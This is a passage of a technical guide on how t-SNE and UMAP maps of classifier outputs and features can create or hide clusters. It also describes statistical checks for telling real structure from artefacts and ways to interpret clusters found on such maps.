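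In 2,000 dimensions, if each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, two points from the same cloud have a squared distance of about 4,000, because each point's random scatter contributes about 2,000. The centre of the cloud has no scatter, so its squared distance from each point is only about 2,000. If the two clouds are close enough together, the average of all the points is nearly as close to each point as the centre of that point's cloud. It then becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and takes affinity away from the other members of their clusters.

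The effect is stronger at low perplexities. At a perplexity of 1, the poison point takes all the affinity, and Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE may then be unable to distinguish a dataset with a silhouette score of 0 from one with a score of 0.42. Large datasets can also be affected at ordinary settings. Adding 220 poison points to a set of 2,225 BBC News articles about five topics halved the silhouette score of the topics on the map. A single poison point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably.

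t-SNE can also miss clusters when nobody has added any points. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Zhirong Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE did not show properly even after reasonable tuning. The absence of a division on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the inputs alike.

### Outliers drawn into clusters

An outlier's affinities for the other points in the original data always add up to at least a fixed minimum, however far away it is. Its affinities on the map have no such minimum and shrink as it moves away. If an outlier is placed too far out on the map, attraction therefore exceeds repulsion and it moves back towards the other points.

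Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller than that. They prove that this ratio can't be much more than 3.27 on a t-SNE map of many points once the optimisation has settled. So an input 1,000 diameters away in the original vectors would be at most about 3.3 diameters away on the map. In their experiments the ratio seldom exceeded 0.2, and t-SNE placed some outliers among the ordinary points.

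PCA maps are better than t-SNE or UMAP maps for finding extreme inputs. In a sample of 5,050 points from financial data, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest. On the BBC News data, t-SNE absorbed even 1,100 distant outliers without disturbing the clusters. UMAP also suppresses outliers and tends to put them deep inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge.

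### How far these results apply to classifier outputs

The arguments in this section are deduced from geometry, not taken from published results. Based on them, maps of ten-class predictions seem less likely to show false structure or hide real structure than maps of long feature vectors.

Adding a constant to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each point in a separate new direction, perpendicular to all the others. For $n$ points, this can require up to $n-1$ dimensions, but the prediction vectors of a model with $K$ classes lie in only $K-1$. In nine dimensions, no more than ten points can have squared distances that all lie within 11% of one another. Such points fit inside a ball so small that the directions from its centre to any two of them are more than a right angle apart, and nine dimensions allow at most ten such directions. The values 101 and 109 differ by about 8%,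 so that dataset can't exist for more than ten predictions from a ten-class model, though milder exaggeration is still possible.

Penultimate features have many more dimensions than class predictions. For random vectors of 512 independent numbers, the standard deviation of the squared distances is only about 6% of their average. Distances between a trained network's features should vary more than this, because the features are not independent and training draws the members of a class together. Even so, a gap on a map of features needs more checking than a gap on a map of ten-class predictions.

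The impostors also keep each point's neighbours in the same order. If a map of an impostor groups cats with cats, each cat is closer to the other cats than to the dogs, though perhaps only slightly. This order is enough to find the inputs most similar to a given photograph, but not to conclude that the model distinguishes two kinds of cat. In noisy data, even the order may be accidental.

A poison point is unlikely among ten-class predictions, because a prediction divided equally among the classes is a distance of 0.95 from complete certainty about any one of them, while confident predictions of the same class almost coincide. One is more plausible among features. If the spread within classes exceeds the spread between them, a typical input is closer to the overall average than to another member of its class. *The Sign Code* describes house-number networks that met this condition. A blank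 or badly blurred image might produce a feature vector near the average, but whether it would spoil a real map is an open question.

The theorem about outliers matters most for logits and features, which have no upper limit. The Euclidean distance between two prediction vectors can't exceed 1.41, so widely spread predictions can't include extreme outliers. A doubtful prediction lies between the class corners, but t-SNE still has to place it near some neighbours. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that t-SNE can hide doubtful predictions.

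### Gaps, sizes and densities

Because each point has its own bandwidth, t-SNE discards most information about density. If one cluster is ten times as spread out as another but otherwise identical, the two appear about the same size on the map. *t-viSNE* (2020), which presents an interactive tool for exploring t-SNE maps, gives an example with three bell-shaped clusters in five dimensions. PCA clearly shows that their densities differ. The tool can restore this information to a t-SNE map by colouring each point by its bandwidth.

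Points on a t-SNE map repel one another, so clusters with more inputs usually cover more area. A cluster's area is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's outputs for its inputs vary.

The distance between two clusters is even less informative. Suppose the bandwidth around a cat photograph is 1, the dogs are 10 away and the trucks are 20 away. The bell curve's height is about $10^{-22}$ at the dogs and $10^{-87}$ at the trucks. Both are effectively zero next to its height at the cat's near neighbours, so t-SNE has almost no information that the dogs are closer than the trucks. The starting positions and the repulsion between points largely determine where the clusters go. De Bodt and colleagues warn that distances between clusters on these maps do not indicate the original distances, and they advise anyone who publishes such a map to say so.

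An empty gap between clusters can also be misleading. De Bodt and colleagues note that on their maps of human genotypes, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, a photograph that a model scores as halfway between cat and dog could appear inside the cat cluster, making the boundary look cleaner than it is.

### Negligible differences between confident predictions

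Because t-SNE sets a separate bandwidth for each point, it can exaggerate tiny differences between confident predictions. Suppose a model gives 1,000 photographs a cat probability above 0.9999. Their prediction vectors are almost identical, and PCA would draw them nearly on top of one another. t-SNE narrows their bandwidths to reach the chosen perplexity. Neighbours at distances of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00003 can then get affinities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, the same affinities that neighbours at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 could get. The photographs may spread over as large an area as a class the model is often unsure about, and negligible differences among them can look like subtypes.

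UMAP carries the same risk, because it gives the nearest neighbour a similarity of 1 whatever the distance.

These clusters may exist in the original vectors. For example, half of the photographs might have most of their remaining probability on dog, and the other half on airplane. If the remaining probability were 0.0001, the two halves would be only 0.00014 apart, but their silhouette score would still be close to 1 if the differences within each half were much smaller. The silhouette score, like t-SNE, doesn't depend on the overall scale of the distances, so it can't show that a difference is too small to matter, although it can expose an impostor made by adding a constant.

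The split between dog and airplane could be dark knowledge, or it could be noise in probabilities that training hardly constrained. Rounding can also contribute, since 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. Before interpreting such a cluster, the practitioner should look at the probabilities and decide whether differences that small matter.

### What no flat picture can keep

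A better algorithm would not remove every error. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions a picture needs to keep neighbours together and other points apart. They represent the data as a graph with a link between each pair of neighbours. A picture preserves the graph if there is a distance $r$ such that all linked points are less than $r$ apart and all unlinked points are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover every link from distances in the picture, while a smaller $\alpha$ allows some overlap.

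Some graphs don't fit on a flat page. Suppose an input has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. With $\alpha=1$, all six must lie within $r$ of the input but at least $r$ from each other, and a plane has room for only five such points.

For more than 82 points and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, Snoeck and colleagues prove that all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need a dimension of at least

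$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

This value grows with $n$, so no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every size of dataset, but it grows slowly. The theorem uses a general definition of dimension under which a plane counts as 3, so with $\alpha=1$ the formula rules out a flat picture only above about a million points. The limits for exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space are much stricter. Snoeck and colleagues cite an older theorem by Reiterman and colleagues, which implies that nearly all graphs of 10,000 points need at least 667 dimensions.

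"Nearly all graphs" means nearly all possible patterns of links, most of which look nothing like the links between neighbouring real inputs. If a model has ten classes, a graph that links all predictions within a fixed distance of one another needs no more than nine dimensions, because the prediction vectors provide the positions. If every class were a separate group in which all the inputs were neighbours, one dimension would be enough. Real classifier outputs fall between these cases and random graphs. Snoeck and colleagues also studied random graphs with built-in clusters and found that the required dimension typically grows with $\log n$, even when the clusters are clear. A flat map may therefore separate the classes correctly but get many individual neighbours wrong.

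### The dispute over maps of cells

These maps have been most fiercely debated in single-cell biology, where each point represents a cell described by its gene activity. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that two-dimensional maps distort the data so badly that they are counterproductive even for exploration.

They first compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original vectors. They measured the difference by Jaccard distance, the share of all the cells on the two lists that appear on only one of them. The average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, the two lists share about 14 of their 30 cells.

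The maps also distorted the larger structure. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. They also found more than 2.5 million small groups of cells in which every pair was the same distance apart. That distance was small in some groups and large in others, but the two kinds looked the same on a UMAP map. Within a group, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew 4- to 200-fold.

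Some of this distortion is unavoidable, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other. Chari and Pachter calculate that a guarantee to preserve all distances between 10,000 cells to within 20%, whatever the data, would take at least 1,842 dimensions. Outputs made up of ten logits never need more than ten dimensions.

Their most worrying example for anyone comparing two classifiers uses pancreas cells from two laboratory techniques. They merged the two sets with two different programs. Both programs mixed the cells to a similar degree in the original vectors, but the UMAP maps showed one result as well mixed and the other as separate. Someone comparing maps from two models to see which separates the classes better could be misled in the same way.

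Chari and Pachter also placed evenly scattered random points on an existing UMAP map of cells, and they formed a structure like that of the cells. A point that wasn't used to make the map can therefore land in a cluster even if it is unrelated to the points there.

The best-known part of the critique is a picture of an elephant. Chari and Pachter wrote a program, Picasso, that forces data into any chosen shape, and by their two measures the elephant preserved the data about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern only distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They added measures of neighbours and classes, and tested three datasets:

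| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of cell types predicted from the ten nearest neighbours on the map | Above 90% | Below 62% |
| Neighbour preservation, ten neighbours | 15% to 40% | Below 5% |

The two sides largely agree that maps lose most of a cell's exact neighbours, but Lause and colleagues found that the new neighbours are usually cells of the same type. The cell types came from earlier clustering of the same data, which might have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion. Their reply makes the elephant a poor argument against t-SNE and UMAP but does not address the rest of Chari and Pachter's paper.

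Researchers seem to disagree about how well a map preserves cell types. Chari and Pachter predicted types from 50 neighbours and got consistently worse results on the maps than in more dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and found that the maps gave similar or better results. The number of neighbours and the choice of datasets may explain part of the difference.

Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores for cell types on the maps than in the original vectors. They take this as a sign that distances in many dimensions are a poor guide to cell types. It may also be that t-SNE exaggerates whatever separation exists, as Bergam and colleagues' theorem suggests. When the labels are reliable, this exaggeration makes real classes easier to see. But someone who finds a class split in two on a map of classifier outputs usually has no labels for the halves, and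 the exaggeration can make a trivial difference look important.

Lause and colleagues accept that maps distort distances, should not be used for quantitative analysis, and can only suggest ideas to check in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues similarly compare maps to microscopes, which reveal things nobody thought to look for. They point out that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although forcing every point into a group arguably distorts the data more. They think people object more to maps because a visual impression can mislead and is hard to dismiss. The measurements support the limited claim that a map can suggest which groups to investigate, but clear gaps on the map are not evidence that the groups are real.

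### How often people misread maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business, and found that researchers most often used maps to confirm something. For example, they treated a visible separation between groups as proof that the measurements could distinguish them. Researchers compared clusters in 46 of the papers (65%), interpreted the axes or regions of the whole map in 34 (48%), and discussed outliers in only five (7%).

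The 65% and 48% figures are not error rates, because PCA was by far the most common method in the sample and its axes and distances have a meaning. Cashman and colleagues say papers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve those distances, but give no count. De Bodt and colleagues cite another 2025 study, in which Jeon and colleagues also point out frequent misuse.

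Cashman and colleagues describe mistakes such as dividing a map into quadrants and treating each as a cluster, or running statistical tests on the reduced coordinates. In one study of mouse brain images, researchers compared how widely the points spread on the map under different conditions, although the method could have distorted those distances. Papers also often left out settings such as the perplexity, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had chosen a value that suited their hypothesis.

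To show density, Cashman and colleagues recommend den-SNE and densMAP, variants of t-SNE and UMAP in which the density of points on the map reflects their density in the original data. Their survey excluded computer science, so it gives no direct evidence of how often people misread maps of classifier outputs.

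## Testing whether the structure is in the original vectors

Suppose a t-SNE map of 10,000 photographs splits the 1,000 dogs into a cluster of 600 and a cluster of 400. Before looking for a difference between the clusters, the practitioner should check whether the original vectors contain two groups. A meaningless split can pass any one of the usual tests, so a convincing case requires several. The tests work better if the practitioner sets aside some inputs at random before drawing the first map and doesn't use them until there is a specific group to check. The examples below assume that the inputs set aside include another 1,000 dogs.

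### Neighbour preservation

For input $i$, let $N_k(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in the original vectors and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours on the map. The neighbour preservation is the share that appears in both lists:

$$\mathrm{NP}_k(i)=\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph's five nearest neighbours are photographs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the original vectors and 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 on the map, three of the five are in both lists and the score is 0.6. The score for the whole map is the average over all inputs. *t-viSNE* compares the same two lists by Jaccard distance. The lists share three of their seven different photographs, so the distance is 1 − 3/7 ≈ 0.57.

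De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best score a given dataset allows is usually unknown, so scores are more useful for comparing maps than for deciding whether one is good enough. Chance gives a lower reference point. A map that placed 10,000 inputs at random would preserve, on average, about 0.1% of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

A map can also score badly and still separate the classes correctly. For example, a map might keep ten classes of 1,000 photographs each completely separate, as they are in the original vectors, but shuffle the photographs within each cluster. Its score would be about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1 with 999. It therefore makes sense to compute the score for several values of $k$, including one close to the size of the group in question.

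The average score doesn't show where the errors are, so it helps to check the scores of individual points too. For the dogs, it also matters where the lost neighbours ended up. If many dogs in the small cluster have original neighbours in the large one, t-SNE has probably split a continuous group. Lost neighbours that ended up elsewhere in the same cluster aren't evidence against the split.

A high neighbour-preservation score is not evidence that groups are separated in the original vectors. Bergam and colleagues' impostor datasets keep every point's neighbours in the same order as in the datasets they imitate, but have almost no separation between groups. The same map therefore gets the same score for an impostor as for the dataset it imitates.

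### Precision and recall in the neighbour graph

t-SNE and UMAP both work out which inputs are neighbours, and how strongly, before they place any points. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, test this graph directly, using labels for the groups that someone expects to see. The precision of an input is the share of its total link weight that goes to inputs with the same label:

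$$P(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\in S(i)}w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\in L(i)}w_{ij}}$$

Here $L(i)$ contains all the inputs linked to $i$, $S(i)$ contains those that share its label, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between $i$ and $j$. If a dog has links of weight 1 and 0.41 to other dogs and a link of weight 0.17 to a cat, its precision is 1.41/1.58, or 0.89. Counting the links without their weights would give 0.67.

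Recall is the share of inputs with the same label as $i$ that are linked to $i$. The two measures should be used together because precision alone favours very small neighbourhoods. Adding links tends to lower precision by including inputs with other labels, but too few links can split a class into disconnected groups. Recall calculated by simple counting is low for large classes because an input with 15 links can reach at most 1.5% of a class of 1,000.

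Together, the measures help explain a missing cluster. If the graph already mixes two classes, redrawing the map from it will not separate them, and the cause is the vectors, the distance or the number of neighbours. If the graph separates the classes but the map doesn't, the cause is how the points were placed. Van der Hoorn and colleagues can also use the measures to choose a perplexity without drawing a map for each value.

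The test works best with labels from outside the map, because clusters chosen on the map pass it too easily. For example, 1,000 predictions spaced evenly along a line from certain cat to certain dog have no gap between them. If the line is cut in the middle, on average more than 99% of a prediction's 15 nearest neighbours still lie in its own half, because only the few predictions near the cut have any neighbours across it.

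### Repeating the map

A second run can come out rotated, reflected or at a different scale without differing in any way that matters. Procrustes alignment removes these differences before comparing two maps. If $A$ and $B$ list the positions of the same inputs, each centred on zero and scaled so that the squared coordinates add up to 1, a common form of the distance is

$$D(A,B)=\min_R\|A-BR\|_F$$

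where $R$ is any rotation or reflection and the double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences. A value of 0 means that the maps match exactly. But a large value can mean only that the same clusters changed places, which is common when t-SNE starts from random positions.

Overlap is easier to interpret when the claim is about one cluster. The practitioner finds clusters in each run and takes the one that best matches the original. If the small dog cluster has 400 photographs, its best match has 420 and they share 380, the overlap is 380 divided by the 440 photographs that are in at least one of the two, or 0.86. If the overlap is often below a half, the cluster has mostly dissolved. The runs should differ in perplexity and inputs as well as in seed. Sampling the inputs with replacement is a poor choice here because it creates duplicates, which can form their own clusters.

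Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured how much UMAP maps of 31 datasets change between runs. Using the default settings, they made 1,000 maps of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, and 100 or 10 maps of each larger one. Stability varied widely across the datasets. On an artificial dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run.

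Their other main example is more troubling. They drew points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution, which has no clusters, and UMAP produced nearly the same map on every run, with the same false patches of high and low density. The median of 1,000 aligned maps looked almost identical to a single one. A likely reason is that every run used the same sample, with the same chance clumps and so much the same neighbours, and the seed changed little except where the points were placed. Someone who repeated the map 1,000 times as a check would have become more confident in a pattern that was only noise.

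Nylund and colleagues suggest disturbing the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% random noise reduced false patterns without much effect on the average quality of the maps. Adding more noise, or leaving out many points, made the maps worse at keeping neighbouring points together but often better at showing the large-scale layout. For classifier outputs, adding the noise to the logits is safer, because noise added directly to probabilities can make them negative.

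Mapping the same sample again with small changes is a limited test, because most of an accidental clump survives when a tenth of the inputs is removed. Mapping the held-out inputs separately is a better check, because the same accident is unlikely to happen twice. Even if a split appears in both maps, it could reflect a real difference that is too small to matter.

### Separation in the original vectors

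The silhouette score can use the clusters from the map and the distances between the original vectors. A value near 0 for the two groups of dogs would be evidence against separate groups, since a typical dog would be about as close to the other group as to its own. A high value wouldn't prove that the groups are separate, because even the evenly spaced row of predictions, cut in the middle, has an average score of about 0.63.

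Another check is to run a clustering algorithm on the original vectors and compare its groups with the clusters on the map, using the same overlap as before. The k-means algorithm, which assigns every point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, will divide any data into however many groups the user specifies, and it would cut the row of predictions in half too. Density-based algorithms such as HDBSCAN can leave points unassigned or find only one group, so agreement with them is stronger evidence. Disagreement with k-means doesn't prove that the map's clusters are false, because k-means often cuts through long, thin clusters that really are separate.

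### Classifiers trained on clusters from the map

A linear classifier trained on the original vectors to tell the two groups of dogs apart can reach high accuracy even if the groups are not real, for two reasons.

High accuracy on the training points is little evidence that two groups are distinct in the original vectors, because a linear classifier with many features can often separate even arbitrary groups. With 512 features, it can separate any two groups containing up to 513 points in total, provided the points have no unusual alignments. If someone split the 1,000 dogs into two groups by coin toss, there would still be about an 80% chance that some linear classifier could separate them perfectly.

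Testing on dogs that the classifier did not train on solves that problem, but the labels still depend on the vectors, because the clusters came from a map of 1,000 dogs that included the test dogs. In the evenly spaced row, a classifier would quickly learn where the cut was and label nearly every test point correctly. High accuracy means that the vectors determine which side of the cut an input is on, which can be true without a gap at the cut.

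Shuffling the labels, a common control, does not show whether the cut follows a gap or runs through the middle of a smooth cloud. In both cases, accuracy is about 50% with the shuffled labels and nearly 100% with the original ones.

The reserve makes a fairer test possible:

1. Train a linear classifier on the original vectors of the mapped dogs, with their clusters as labels. If there are many features, shorten the vectors with PCA first or penalise large weights, so that the classifier can't fit coin tosses.
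2. Use it to compute a score for each of the 1,000 reserved dogs. The score is a weighted sum of the dog's features, and so gives its position along a single direction.
3. Plot a histogram of these scores.

Two humps in the histogram with few dogs between them are evidence that the division is real. A single hump, or a flat histogram as in the row of predictions, suggests that t-SNE created a division that isn't in the data. The histogram has to use the reserved dogs, because overfitting could create a gap among the mapped ones. The histogram can miss a real gap that no single direction reveals, such as one between a core and a ring around it.

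### When the labels come from elsewhere

The circularity disappears if the labels don't depend on the map. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) had such labels in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*. They studied 38,019 very simple programs, a restricted kind of Turing machine, that accept a string of symbols if it contains an A or a 0. All the programs classified 28 test strings correctly, but by different methods. The researchers described each program by 420 numbers, which measure how its 15 rules respond when one of the strings becomes more common.

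A UMAP map of the programs showed a large cluster apart from the rest. In these programs, accepted and rejected strings shared no intermediate states. Snikkers and colleagues warn that misleading patterns on UMAP maps are not uncommon, so they checked this one in two other ways. On a PCA map, the same programs again formed a distinct cluster, and the first component had a correlation of −0.97 with a measure of how much the paths of accepted and rejected strings overlapped. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the programs without overlap from the others. In the version of the data that worked best, it classified all 38,019 programs correctly, each while held out of the training set. With shuffled labels, the accuracy was 50%. On a harder task, sorting programs into six degrees of overlap, accuracy reached 99%, and every misclassified program was placed in a neighbouring degree.

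This is convincing because the overlap comes from running the programs, without using the map or the 420 numbers. Overfitting was also unlikely, since there were 90 times as many programs as numbers. The classifier shows that the vectors contain the property, and the PCA map supports the claim that the programs form a separate group. The evidence for the smaller clusters on the UMAP map is weaker, because Snikkers and colleagues matched them to rules by trial and error, looking for ones that coloured the visible clusters neatly.

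Classifier outputs often come with labels that neither the network nor the map used, such as the camera that took a photograph or the year it was taken. Yang and colleagues used such labels in their test on merged CIFAR-10 classes, where they scored their groups against the original classes.

### Probing before plotting

When the property of interest is known in advance, it may be better to train a probe first and draw the map later, if at all. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022), in *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, argue that probes should always come before a visual check with t-SNE. Clear clusters that match the labels imply that a probe can succeed, but a probe can also succeed when no clusters are visible. A property can take up one direction out of 768 and have almost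 no influence on which inputs are nearest neighbours, so someone who looked only at the map would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented it.

They found such a case among their maps of sentence vectors from BERT, a language model. The probe was accurate, but the map had no visible clusters. Another map had two clusters, but these were unrelated to the classes in question.

A probe's accuracy is informative only when compared with a baseline. On ambiguous sentences, a probe on one set of BERT vectors reached 58%, above the 50% expected from guessing, but a classifier using weighted word counts reached 66%. The probe beat the word counts at telling complex sentences from simple ones, but the complex sentences were nearly twice as long on average, so it may have detected little more than length. For photographs, a comparable baseline would use average colour and brightness.

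Bhattacharya and colleagues say that classes which form clusters are linearly separable. That is usually true, but not when a class has two clusters with another class between them. Their probe could handle such cases because it had a hidden layer. A linear probe might fail, so its failure doesn't prove that the property is absent.

The larger difficulty is that a probe needs labels, and people often draw a map because they don't yet know what to look for. For example, they would have to suspect that the difference between light and dark digits mattered before they could probe for it. In such cases, they need to draw the map first to find a property they can then test with a probe.

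### Structureless data

*t-viSNE* lists clusters in random data among the known pitfalls of t-SNE, and it is the only one its tool does not address. The direct remedy is to map random data too, with the same number of points and dimensions as the real data and preferably the same overall shape. For the dogs, the random data would be 1,000 vectors drawn from a single normal distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix as the dogs' centred logits. If the real map used probabilities, the random logits go through softmax first. Everything after that, including the perplexity and any PCA, stays the same.

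If the random maps split into clusters as clean as the real ones, the split among the dogs is not evidence of anything. To put a number on the comparison, the practitioner needs a score that a program can compute without anyone choosing clusters by eye, such as the silhouette score after k-means divides the original vectors into two groups. If $b$ of $m$ random datasets score at least as high as the real one, the probability of doing so well by chance is about

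$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

With 19 random datasets and none scoring as high, $p$ is 0.05. With 99 it is 0.01.

To test a judgement made by eye, the practitioner can mix the real map of the dogs with 19 random ones and ask a colleague who has not seen any of them to pick the one with the clearest clusters. A colleague who could see no difference would choose the real map one time in 20.

These comparisons rule out only one kind of structureless data, a bell-shaped cloud. The classes that Hoyt and Owen found are comet-shaped, so they might differ clearly from the random data without containing any subtypes.

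### An untrained network

Mapping a random cloud of points shows what structure the mapping method can create by itself, while mapping features from an untrained network shows how much of the structure was already in the images. This second test runs the same inputs through the same architecture with random weights, maps the features with identical settings, and uses the same score to compare the result with the trained network's map.

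Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a small example in which a network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. It classified 86.5% of the test photographs correctly. Its penultimate features had 16 dimensions. On a t-SNE map of the test photographs, a photograph's nearest neighbour had the same label 78% of the time, compared with about 62% for untrained features.

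Training accounts for only 16 of the 28 percentage points by which the trained map's 78% exceeds the 50% expected from guessing between two equal classes. The other 12 were already present in the untrained map, although the book describes it as having no visible structure. The trained map also understates what the features contain, because the network's final linear layer reached 86.5% using the same 16 feature values. Counting nearest neighbours in the original 16 dimensions, instead of on the map, would measure the features directly. These figures come from a classroom demonstration in a book that, according to its preface, an AI model wrote, so they are better as an illustration than as evidence about networks in general.

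Groups in the pixels can also exist in the features, so the clusters can be real even when the score is high before training, as it was for Rauber and colleagues' MNIST network.

### What to publish with a map

Maps often reach readers who never see the tests behind them. Nylund and colleagues describe a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The project published a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race, and critics objected that its neat clusters wrongly implied that race is biologically determined. The map included nothing to show readers how far to trust the gaps between clusters.

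De Bodt and colleagues recommend giving the software version and all the settings, and publishing the code if possible. When a map is central to the argument, they also ask for a measure of its quality, such as neighbour preservation. Researchers should say if a map prompted a later analysis, because readers will otherwise assume that the hypothesis came first. Maps made by other methods or with other settings can go in a supplement. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, they would keep the two axes on the same scale and remove the ticks, because readers may use them to measure distances.

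The description should also include how the inputs were selected, because selection can produce clusters. Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote a short algorithm to force clusters onto a t-SNE map. It starts from the two most distant sentences of opposite classes, then keeps each sentence that is near its own class's starting sentence or far from the other class's. They applied it to ambiguous and unambiguous sentences that their probe could barely tell apart, and discarded half of them. They also suspect that maps without clusters often go unreported, partly because visual separation is hard to quantify.

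Nylund and colleagues propose several ways to show how much a map varies, including a row of maps from different runs and a single map with an ellipse around each point to show its range of positions. The row of maps is better for a claim about clusters, because a reader can see the clusters merge or divide. They have not yet tested which display helps readers most.

For the dogs, a caption with invented results might read:

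> This t-SNE map shows 10,000 photographs not used in training, based on Euclidean distances between their centred logits (perplexity 30, PCA start). Colours show the true labels, which t-SNE did not use. The map preserves 31% of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours, and distances between clusters have no meaning. The two clusters of dogs appeared in 18 of 20 runs on random 90% subsets, and at perplexities from 15 to 100. None of 99 structureless datasets gave as high a silhouette score. A linear classifier trained on these dogs gave 1,000 reserved dogs scores that formed two humps.

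## Finding out what a cluster of inputs has in common

Once the small group of dogs has passed the tests in the original vectors, someone has to find out what its photographs share. The first common feature a person notices after opening a few of them is often the wrong answer, so it is safer to treat it as a guess and test it on photographs that weren't used to form it.

### From a group to a description

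The practitioner first needs a rule for deciding from an input's original vector whether it belongs to the group. The linear classifier from the earlier test provides one. A dog belongs to the small group if its score lies on that group's side of the gap between the two humps. An outline drawn by hand on the map wouldn't work for the reserved dogs, because they have no position there.

In *Cluster and then Embed*, Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025) go further and find all the groups in the original vectors before drawing any map. They then map each group separately and arrange the maps together by shifting, rotating and reflecting them. The groups therefore don't depend on the map, but groups from a clustering algorithm need testing too.

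The rest of the procedure has four steps:

1. Open random samples from the centre of the group, from its edge and from the groups nearest to it in the original vectors. About 25 photographs from each will fit on a screen.
2. Colour the map by true label, predicted label, confidence and any metadata, such as the source or date of each photograph.
3. Write a description that another person could apply to a single photograph.
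4. Ask someone who doesn't know the groups to apply the description to the reserved photographs, and compare the answers with the rule.

Colouring the points by label, confidence or source can reveal different explanations for a group. Where the predicted label differs from the dataset's label, at least one of them is wrong. Low confidence throughout a group suggests that its inputs are ambiguous or unfamiliar to the model. If nearly all the photographs in a group came from one website, the source may explain the group better than any feature of the dogs.

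In the gene data that Liu and colleagues studied, metadata explained why the model predicted that some variants within one short stretch of the BRCA1 protein were harmful and others were not. The variants without predicted harm all changed a single letter of DNA, while those predicted to be harmful deleted, inserted or duplicated letters. Over the whole gene, after Liu and colleagues had corrected the likely errors, 72% of the variants predicted to be harmful were deletions, insertions or duplications, compared with 5% of the others. This makes biological sense because a deletion or insertion can also alter the parts of the protein that come after it.

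Someone who tries twenty unrelated metadata fields should expect about one to pass a 5% significance test by chance, so any match is worth checking on the reserved inputs.

### Why central examples mislead

Suppose the twelve photographs nearest the centre of the small group all show golden retrievers on grass. "Outdoors", "on grass" and "golden retriever on grass" all fit these twelve equally well. The reserved dogs can separate the three descriptions. In this invented example, the rule puts 400 of them in the small group and 600 in the large one:

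| Description | Matches in the small group | Matches in the large group | Share of the small group that matches | Share of all matches that are in the small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 380 | 430 | 95% | 47% |
| On grass | 350 | 60 | 88% | 85% |
| Golden retriever on grass | 120 | 5 | 30% | 96% |

"Outdoors" fits nearly the whole small group but also most of the large one. Images that fit "golden retriever on grass" are nearly always in the small group, but the description leaves out 70% of that group. Only "on grass" scores well in both columns. Looking at the edge of the small group could have suggested this earlier, because a black terrier on grass is just inside it and a golden retriever on a carpet is just outside.

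Central examples also share some features by chance. If ten unrelated features each appear in 80% of all dog photographs, there is about an even chance that at least one appears in all twelve central photographs. The samples from neighbouring groups help to identify these accidental features, because a feature that is just as common there can't explain why the model separates the groups.

A cluster name that is too narrow can do more harm than one that is too broad. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a test in which the model did badly on people wearing glasses. An automated search returned men wearing glasses, so a user might have wrongly concluded that the model was biased by gender. One description can also cover several clusters. In another example from the paper, a model did badly on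 photographs of ties without people, but those of cats wearing ties were separate from the others in the model's feature space.

### Common patterns and their rival explanations

Four patterns appear on many maps of classifier outputs, and each has several possible causes.

| Pattern | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One class in two groups | Real subtypes, two image sources, two kinds of background, many copies of a few images | Compare sources and backgrounds, then remove copies and repeat the map |
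| Two classes in one group | Objects that look alike, labels with overlapping meanings, a shared background, a layer that doesn't separate the classes | Read the label definitions, then try another layer |
| A bridge between two classes | Ambiguous inputs, images that contain both objects, an artefact of the map | Open the images in order along the bridge and plot their probabilities |
| A small island with a foreign label | Wrong labels, near-copies, a rare subtype, an object that both classes share | Open every image in the island and its nearest neighbours in the original vectors |

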